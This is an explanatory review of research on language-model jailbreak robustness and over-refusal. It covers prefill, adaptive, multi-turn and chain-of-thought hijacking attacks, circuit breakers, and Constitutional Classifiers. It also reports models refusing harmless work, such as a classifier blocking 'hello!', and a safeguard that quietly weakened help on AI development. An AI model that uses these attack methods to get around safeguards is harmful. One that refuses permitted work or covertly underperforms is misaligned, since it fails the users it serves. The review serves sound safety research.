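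A perfect record of refusing plain requests can hide large differences between models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. When the models always picked the most likely token, none gave a harmful answer.

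The researchers then looked at answers the models could have given instead. They kept at most the two likeliest tokens at each step, for eight steps, which gave up to 256 possible openings per request. A judge model labeled the harmful ones, and the researchers added up their probabilities:

H = Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful opening y to the request x.

This hidden probability was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about a hundred times higher, though both models had the same perfect score. Both Qwen models were at 0.004. But when the researchers applied 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest value for each request, the Qwen models reached about 0.91, compared with 0.782 for Mistral and 0.144 for Llama. So a model can be very unlikely to answer a plain request harmfully and still be among the easiest to break when someone changes the prompt.

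This evidence is limited because eight tokens are only the beginning of an answer and all the models were small. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so their results undermine the inference that a model that refuses harmful requests is robust, but don't directly address over-refusal. A model can also give no harmful answers without refusing every request. Zhang and colleagues, who drew their harmful requests from the same benchmark, found that the same version of Mistral refused only 38 percent of them in plain text. Some of its other answers were presumably too vague or evasive to count as harmful.

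The newest large test, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), covers much stronger models. It uses 430 pieces of vulnerable software and makes three requests about each: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a working exploit an attacker could use. Explanations count as safe and exploits as risky. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much more work it would take to turn it into an attack, and those ratings classed 157 as safe and 273 as risky.

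Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 percent (GPT-6 Astra) and 62 percent (Claude Opus 5.5) of the safe ones. Opus 5.5 refused more than twice as many safe requests as GPT-6 Astra. It might also resist disguised risky requests better than GPT-6 Astra, but this test used only direct ones.

These models refused all the proofs of concept, so they hardly distinguished the dangerous ones from the less dangerous ones. On the benchmark's main measure, a rule that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else would have scored slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer proofs of concept more often than the riskier ones, at 93 percent versus 76 percent.

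Part of the difficulty is that even experts disagree about what is safe and what is risky. In about 18 percent of the pairs of expert ratings that Saebo and colleagues compared, one expert rated the proof of concept safe and the other rated it risky, so no classifier could have agreed with both.

Explaining a legitimate purpose didn't reliably help either. On a smaller set of tasks, Opus 5.5 complied with 53 percent of safe requests when the user gave no background, and 37 to 51 percent when the user mentioned coursework, defensive work, a client's security test or a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5 percent to as low as 21 percent, depending on the explanation.

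Biology has the same measurement problem. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic compare prompts that have the same framing but differ in risk, and conclude that refusal rates alone rank models in the wrong order.

### Can a defense reduce both errors?

Many defenses that researchers add to existing models mostly make them stricter. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that very cautious defenses often increase safety but also cause needless refusals, and that the effect depends heavily on the model. One such defense, Self-Defend, made a Gemma model fully refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts.

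Tests on ordinary tasks can miss over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses refused less than 1 percent of science, math and programming questions on average, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. The paper's own method, which combines a score for the user's prompt with a score for the model's response, raised XSTest refusals by about 3 points. A developer who tested only on math problems would have concluded that all three caused almost no over-refusal.

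In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a defense that reduces both errors at once. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text while writing an answer. Some harmless prompts also produce widely spread attention, so the defense compares the spread during each answer with a baseline from that answer's prompt. If attention stays unusually spread out, the defense weakens or partly reverses the changes that one layer of the network makes to the text's internal representation. Across seven kinds of jailbreak and three main models, it stopped more attacks on average than the competing defenses and refused fewer harmless requests.

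That result is what better separation should produce. However, the defense's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and an attacker who studied the defense might find a way around it. Still, the result and the newer safety classifiers that refuse less than their predecessors show that a model can be made more robust without more needless refusals.

### Why Claude Fable 5 blocked so much

Many of the false positives on Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, came from the safety margin that Anthropic built into its classifiers. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, and because of the margin, they also block any other request that doesn't look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

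In cybersecurity, the margin mostly covers work that Anthropic considers low-risk but that could help attackers or defenders, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected many of these requests to get through but knew the classifiers would block a large fraction. It meant to allow debugging, log analysis and incident response, and it counts any blocks there as likely false positives.

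Users noticed within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register, collected their complaints. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier had triggered on a session containing only the word "hello!" The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that it flagged the word "cancer". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a security job. A wide margin around biology can explain the flag on "cancer", but it's harder to see how it explains the one on "hello!"

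Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This isn't a false positive rate, because it includes correct triggers and counts sessions rather than requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and a triggered session had one block, 5 percent of sessions would mean one blocked request in 400. The average also includes people who never mention biology or hacking, so a biologist could trigger the safeguards much more often even if the figure is accurate.

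An anonymous user's small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how uneven the blocking was. The user gave Fable 5 15 multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects. It blocked 43 of the 120, while Opus 4.8 answered them all:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
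| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school math, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 15 questions per subject, but the classifier blocked more high-school biology than virology, which suggests it was reacting to the subject rather than the danger. The results for computer security fit Anthropic's policy, which allows educational questions about hacking.

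Fable 5 usually passed a blocked request to a weaker Claude model, so many users still got an answer, but not from the model they had chosen. This also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent if blocked questions counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

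Another group of safeguards could make Fable 5's help less effective, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. After protests from developers and researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

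The margin then widened in some domains and narrowed in others. At the end of June, as the US government lifted export controls on the model, Anthropic added a cyber classifier to stop a bypass that researchers had reported. The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Questions about symptoms and lab results should mostly get through, but the system still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't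 use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from risky ones and still generally triggers on the risky ones. This is plausible, because a classifier that blocks nearly all of biology leaves a lot of room for improvement. But the company doesn't report how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 percent fall came from better separation and how much from a looser threshold. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 1.7 cuts false positives by 85 percent, from 31 to under 5 percent, but it also raises the share of disguised harmful requests that get through from 31 to 75 percent.

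### Was the margin a good idea?

The best argument for the margin is that if the classifier starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only material that was probably harmless. As of June 30, Anthropic believed that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor in this way.

A margin works best against attacks that are only a little better than asking openly. In the invented example, a weak disguise that lowers the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 2 gets through 31 percent of the time with a threshold of 1.5, and 16 percent with a threshold of 1. A disguise that makes harmful requests look like harmless ones, with scores around 0, gets through 93 percent of the time with a threshold of 1.5 and 84 percent with a threshold of 1. A margin does little against a request that doesn't look like biology or hacking at all.

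The margin also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The earlier release was probably a good trade for a philosopher or an economist, who would rarely have triggered the classifiers. Fable 5 also held up well in at least one outside comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated $14,000. It's hard to know how much the margin contributed to this result, because Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

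Blocking harmless material as a safety margin can even hurt a model's reputation for robustness. When classifiers block more of it, people have more to unblock, and a screenshot of each success can look like a jailbreak.

More seriously, refusals can keep people from doing their work. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Saebo and colleagues recount, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of its defense, so it switched to open-weight models it could run itself.

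Attackers can make the same switch. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval almost never refused, and they completed between 59 and 64 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Strict safeguards on a closed model can therefore push defenders toward tools with weaker safeguards while hindering attackers fairly little, at least on tasks the open models can already do. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, which are the ones Anthropic says it most wants to block.

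Developers can reduce refusals of legitimate requests by giving the safeguards more information than the request contains. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verifying that one user is a virologist lets a developer treat two identically worded requests differently, which no threshold on the wording can do. Verification doesn't help people who haven't gone through it, and a company in the middle of a cyberattack may not have time to apply for a similar program.

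## Which models known for heavy safety training were later broken?

Llama 2-Chat, Claude 2, models with "circuit breakers" and the reasoning models of 2025 all did well in published jailbreak tests, but researchers later broke all of them. The new attack was usually a kind the earlier tests had left out. In one case, the earlier testers had tried the kind of attack that later worked but had run it badly.

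### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's Llama 2-Chat was notorious for refusing harmless questions, but it also resisted attacks that worked on most other open-weight models. The best evidence is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Among the open-weight models, attacks worked least often on average against the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Handwritten jailbreaks worked in 0.8 percent of attempts on the 7B version, compared with 58 percent on Mistral 7B. The strongest attack on the 7B Llama, an automated search that uses the model's internal calculations, worked in 32.5 percent of attempts.

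That attack had done much better in the paper that introduced it, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A single string of text found by the search got harmful help from the same model on 88 percent of the requests used in the search and 84 percent of new ones. The two teams used different requests and judged success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the older paper alone gave little reason to think Llama 2-Chat was hard to jailbreak, at least for an attacker who had downloaded it.

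Two months after HarmBench, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported success on all 50 of its harmful requests for every size of Llama 2-Chat. The attack used a search guided by the probabilities a model assigns to its possible first words to get past refusals. The best earlier success rates were 92 percent for the smallest version and below 40 percent for the two larger ones, measured partly on different requests.

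The result depended heavily on adapting the attack to the model. The team's fixed prompt never worked on Llama 2-Chat, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect defense. A partly adapted version worked on half the requests for the smallest model, and the full version worked on all of them.

Meta couldn't fix the copies of Llama 2-Chat that people had already downloaded, so any improvement had to come in a later model. The partly adapted attack was enough to get harmful help from the 8B version of Llama 3 on every request, which suggests that Llama 3 was, if anything, easier to break.

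The same was true of Llama 3.1. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested it with a prompt optimized for OpenAI's GPT-4o and not adapted to Llama. The 8B version gave unsafe answers to 94.5 percent of 200 English requests, and the 70B version to 47.5 percent. Yet when Kapoor and colleagues tried known jailbreak templates on four small models, the 8B version was the least affected. The newer Llama models can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which old attacks a tester picks.

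### Claude 2 and Claude 2.1

Anthropic's Claude 2 earned much of its reputation by resisting attacks that researchers had built against other models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* tested closed models with attack strings developed on open-weight ones. At least one string worked for 86.6 percent of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 47.9 percent on the older Claude Instant, but only 2.1 percent on Claude 2.

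Claude also resisted attacks in HarmBench, where no method succeeded in more than 4.8 percent of attempts on Claude 2 or 4.1 percent on Claude 2.1. However, HarmBench reports results for only seven attack methods on the Claude models, compared with 15 on Llama 2-Chat, mostly because the others need access that Anthropic doesn't give. Some of Claude's apparent robustness was therefore due to Anthropic keeping the model's internals private.

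There were already signs that other attacks worked. In the 2023 paper, the researchers got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by putting a short, innocent-looking exchange before the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues list earlier success rates from two other teams of 61 percent on Claude 2.0 and 68 percent on Claude 2.1.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude using a feature of Anthropic's API that let users write the beginning of Claude's answer, which made a refusal much less likely. Anthropic promoted this feature in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to skip preambles and enforce formats. The researchers compared this attack with one they had developed on GPT-4 and then used on Claude. The table shows the share of 50 requests on which each attack succeeded at least once.

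| Model | Attack carried over from GPT-4 | Attack through the interface feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Claude 2.1 was still the hardest of these models to break. The attack through the interface needed up to 100 tries per request, compared with at most ten for Claude 2.0. With 100 tries, even a model that rarely gives harmful answers may well give one. GPT-4, which judged the answers, also wrongly counted several of Claude 2.1's as harmful.

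Anthropic eventually removed the feature. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, according to Agno's April 2026 software changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*. The changelog gives no reason, so the removal may have had nothing to do with jailbreaks. Removing the feature closes off one route to a harmful answer but doesn't make the model itself better at refusing.

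The later Claude models have kept some of their predecessors' strengths and weaknesses. In 2025, Atil and colleagues tried a jailbreak prompt optimized for GPT-4o on Claude Sonnet 4, and it failed on all 200 English requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of the same requests when they were asked plainly, so the jailbreak seems to have made it more cautious. But the same technique worked on 44 percent of the requests in Turkish, 45 percent in Chinese and 47.5 percent in Swahili. Sonnet 4 refused nearly all the plain requests in those languages, so it could recognize harm in them but failed to recognize the jailbreak.

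### Why safety training covers less than a model can do

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for failures like these.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. To test this, Wei and colleagues changed one of their attacks so that its instructions no longer discouraged a refusal, and the attack then failed on every request.

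The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a very wide range of text, including rare languages, codes and odd formats, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. The model can therefore understand some requests that are very unlike anything it has learned to refuse. Sonnet 4's results in Turkish and Chinese fit this explanation well, although Atil and colleagues couldn't confirm it because they didn't have access to Anthropic's training data.

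Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, a predecessor of Claude 2. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, and Anthropic had called Claude v1.3 less susceptible to attacks. The attacks succeeded on over 96 percent of the test requests, including all 32 that the researchers had taken or adapted from the companies' red-teaming. The companies had trained their models with examples like these, so the training had apparently taught the models to refuse such requests only in their usual wording.

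If this account is right, making models larger won't solve the problem. A larger model still has conflicting goals. It also learns to understand more unusual kinds of text, so safety training leaves more of them uncovered unless the developer broadens it. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Their account is influential but not proven. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. The two explanations can be hard to separate, since an attack may use an unfamiliar format and conflicting instructions at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) investigates such combinations, on the theory that a model might resist each technique alone but not all together.

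In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." They suspected that safety training had mostly taught the model to produce these openings. This weakness helps explain why the attacks on Llama 2-Chat and Claude 2 both concentrated on the start of the answer.

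"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared Llama 2-Chat with the version of Llama 2 that hadn't had safety training. That version gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of test requests, compared with 0 percent for Llama 2-Chat. When its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot," its rate fell to 2.1 percent. A model with no safety training already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the first few words of an answer.

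Qi and colleagues also measured how far safety training had changed the model at each point in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(k) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summed over every possible next token w,

where p and q are the probabilities that the safety-trained and untrained models give to w as the kth token of the answer. If training changed nothing at that point, D(k) is zero. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. So once an answer has begun in a harmful way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the untrained model would. Given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time.

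Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. A model that learns from feedback on its own answers soon refuses from the first word, so it gets almost no practice at stopping later. Qi and colleagues trained a model on added examples that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, which made it more resistant to several common attacks.

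Later studies show that shallow refusal is at least partly fixable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal states become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, and it uses those signs to bring back the refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful continuations 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Attackers can still use weaknesses that are unrelated to how an answer starts.

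### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers were an attempt to prevent harmful output without relying on refusals. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an attacker can disguise a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it writes something harmful. Training that disrupts those states should therefore work however the request is disguised.

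Their method compares the internal states of the original model with those of the model in training. On harmful text, it pushes the new states away from the old ones. On harmless text, it keeps them the same. In simplified form, training minimizes

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖,

where h and h′ are the old and new states on harmful text, and g and g′ are the old and new states on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of training, all the weight is on the first term, and by the end both terms count equally. A model that has had this training tends to produce nonsense or stop when it begins a harmful answer.

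Zou and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 model on harmful requests, both without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 percent and barely changed the model's score on a test of general ability. They also seemed to fix shallow refusal, since the success rate of attacks that supplied the start of the answer fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. For Cygnet, a version with further defenses from Gray Swan, the average was 0.8 percent, and all but one of the attacks failed completely. Several of the researchers had worked at Gray Swan, so the company had a stake in the outcome.

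A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the tests, in which the attacker can alter the numbers that represent the input inside the model instead of using real words. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6 percent on Llama 3 and 15.7 percent on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious of these low rates because in other areas of machine learning, an attacker with this much freedom almost always succeeds. Tuning the attack better raised the rates to 51.7 and 57.2 percent. When they also checked 20 answers per request instead of one, giving the attack more chances to succeed, both rates rose to 100 percent.

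This attack requires access to the model's internals, so we can infer little from it about closed chatbots. Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agreed that it mostly matters for open-weight models. They also had a 100 percent success rate on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2-Chat.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used a much more realistic test. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack the models in an ordinary chat window, with up to 30 minutes per attempt and no limit on messages. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. The red-teamers could lead a model to harmful output gradually over a conversation, and about 92 percent of their successful attacks took more than one message.

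Human attackers succeeded on 70.4 percent of the requests for Cygnet. Li and colleagues warn that this result can't be compared directly with the one for automated attacks, because they couldn't run those attacks on Cygnet themselves and because people had more freedom than the attacks did. But while Cygnet had done better than the ordinary circuit-breaker model against automated attacks, people broke it more often. A developer who had used the automated tests to choose between the two would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

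None of these tests covered a later version of Cygnet, so they don't show whether Gray Swan fixed the problem. Researchers have kept developing defenses that use a model's internal states, and some of these have also proved vulnerable. JBShield, which checks for internal signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking, stopped every attack of one kind in its original test on Llama 3. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack to suppress these signs, and it succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average. They then built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded only 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This test is more convincing than one using old attacks, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defense and the attack.

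Circuit breaking still blocks some methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) is about recovering abilities that researchers have deliberately locked behind a password, rather than about jailbreaks. Its method recovered 99 percent of the locked ability from ordinary models and none from models that also had circuit breakers. It recovered 97 percent from a circuit-breaker model that another team had released, but that model's writing became much less coherent.

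### Reasoning models

By 2025 many researchers expected reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, to be safer than their predecessors. A model that works through a request before answering has a chance to detect what a disguised request is for and check whether its rules allow it to help. OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2025 seemed to support this, because o3 and o4-mini did clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

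*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere, found that reasoning can also make models easier to jailbreak. Its attack has a model spend a long time on harmless reasoning, which can make the model lose track of the harm in the accompanying request. The researchers tried the attack on 100 harmful requests and ran three earlier attacks on reasoning models for comparison. The table shows the success rates.

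| Model | Best of three earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had looked far more robust than the other models under the earlier attacks but did no better than o4-mini under the new one. The new attack had an advantage because it used each model's responses to improve its next attempt. Researchers also tend to put more effort into their own attack than into the ones they compare it with. Even so, a rise from 22 to 94 percent is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the comparison.

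To find out why the attack worked, Zhao and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. They found a pattern in its internal activations that strongly affected whether it refused. Removing the pattern raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 1 percent. On harmful requests, the pattern weakened as more unrelated reasoning came before the answer, and the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt fell. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the signs of harm became clearer as the text got longer, but that text was itself harmful, while the text here was mostly harmless.

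Press coverage made the finding sound more general than it was. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reported that success rates rose from 27 percent with minimal reasoning to 51 percent with a natural amount and 80 percent with extended reasoning. Those numbers come from a pilot experiment on one open-weight model, s1-32B. When Zhao and colleagues changed the reasoning setting on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72 percent of the time at the minimal setting, 76 percent at low and 68 percent at high. With only 50 requests, these differences amount to a few answers and could easily be chance, so more reasoning didn't clearly make the model easier or harder to jailbreak.

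The study shows that reasoning isn't reliable protection, because an attacker can influence what the model reasons about. It doesn't show that reasoning models are easier to jailbreak than other models. Its results are compatible with OpenAI's if reasoning about a request's purpose makes a model harder to jailbreak, and an attacker can reverse that effect by diverting the reasoning to something else.

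The researchers suggested countering the attack by tracking a model's safety signals while it reasons and drawing its attention back to the harmful part of the request when those signals weaken. According to Nolan, early tests were promising. OpenAI's newer models also have more protection. GPT-5-mini was somewhat harder to break than o4-mini, though it was tested on fewer requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's activation monitoring and GPT-6 Astra's better refusal training may also help, but OpenAI's published results don't show how well either model resists this attack.

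### Were the original tests wrong?

The earlier test results for these models were mostly narrow. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues measured how well 18 existing attack methods worked, and they warned that no model resisted every attack. Their results for Llama 2-Chat and Claude 2 can be accurate even though Andriushchenko and colleagues later broke both models with a different method. It was a mistake to treat a low success rate for those 18 methods as a low success rate for attacks in general.

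HarmBench's own defense had the same limitation. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, against the automated attack that had worked best on Llama 2-Chat. That attack then succeeded only 5.9 percent of the time on R2D2, compared with around 30 percent on the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat. But another attack in the same benchmark still worked on R2D2 about 61 percent of the time, and Andriushchenko and colleagues soon reached a 100 percent success rate with an attack that looked unlike anything in its training.

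The circuit-breaker test that Schwinn and Geisler repeated is different because the original figure was misleading even for the attack it described. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker almost unlimited freedom, but implemented the attack too weakly to exploit it. Their results with ordinary prompts have held up better. Li and colleagues broke the same models by another route, but that doesn't show that the automated attacks would have worked.

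Defenders can reply that no safeguard stops every attack and that these defenses still made attackers work harder, which the evidence partly supports. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a fixed prompt that broke GPT-3.5 on every request but never worked on Llama 2-Chat. Claude 2.1 took up to ten times as many tries to break as Claude 2.0. Circuit breakers stopped most automated attacks, so Li and colleagues had to pay skilled people to spend time on each request. Many people who want harmful help have neither the skill nor the patience to do this themselves.

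However, the extra effort needed to jailbreak these models doesn't always last, because once someone invents an attack, others can reuse it. Andriushchenko and colleagues published their code, and a year later Atil and colleagues could apply one of their prompts to six models without repeating the original work. Xu and colleagues point out that a defender has to anticipate every way through, since an attacker needs only one.

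It's also hard to say how much effort the defenses added. In Li and colleagues' tests, a successful attack took an average of 13.9 minutes on the ordinary circuit-breaker model and 16.5 minutes on Cygnet. They didn't report a time for the same model without a defense, so the defenses could have added a lot of time or almost none. The averages also leave out failed attempts, which might have succeeded with more than 30 minutes. Cygnet took slightly longer to break, but people broke it on more of the requests, so which model was harder to jailbreak depends on the measure used.

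## Are models guarded by separate safety classifiers harder to break?

Models guarded by separate safety classifiers are harder to break, at least for the kinds of requests the classifiers cover. Llama 2-Chat, Claude 2 and the circuit-breaker models relied mostly on training that changed the model itself. A separate classifier gives the attacker a second system to beat. Finding a universal jailbreak against the best classifiers can take a skilled person many hours. But skilled attackers have found ways through, and classifiers give very little protection to models that people can download.

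The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard several Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list needs to include allowed content because without it a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

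A classifier needs many examples to learn from, and real attacks are scarce. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the paper behind the announcement, had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers for every category on the list. They translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless conversations so that the classifiers would block harmless content less often.

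If a new threat appears, the developer can quickly add a rule and generate new examples. But the classifiers are trained on disguises that the developer thought of or its models generated, so they may do worse on new ones, just as refusal training does.

The original system used two classifiers, both of them language models. One checks the user's prompt before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token t, it estimates

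s(t) = the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given its first t tokens,

and the system cuts the answer off as soon as s(t) passes a threshold. This lets users see the text as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

### The prototype and the improved version

Anthropic first tested a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic also told the attackers how the system was built.

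No single jailbreak got the guarded model to answer all ten questions. In nine of 113 reports, the model answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. They estimate that the effort took 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and describe it cautiously as over 3,000 hours.

Even these partial successes may overstate what attackers got. Many of the best reports worked by exploiting the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right details. One reported jailbreak seemed universal but depended on a bug that kept sending users up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but a flaw elsewhere in the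 system is just as useful to an attacker.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. The attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a model with no safety training and 14 percent on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. So on these prompts, refusal training contributed very little and the classifiers did most of the work. (The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers often missed the point.)

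The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. For the improved version, the researchers wrote a longer list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. With the same rules about weapons, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. With narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons, it refused 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model and used 23.7 percent more compute. The difference in refusals was about 19 out of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

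Anthropic tested the chemical weapons version of its classifiers with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time against Claude with the classifiers.

These results are impressive, but people can easily combine them into a claim that no single test supports. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half of all traffic, while the system with very few extra refusals had faced only automated attacks:

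| System | Forbidden content | Main test | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 active attackers, no universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved | Same | Replayed prompts from the prototype's attackers | About 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons | 10,000 generated attacks, 4.4% successful | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

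### The public challenge of February 2025

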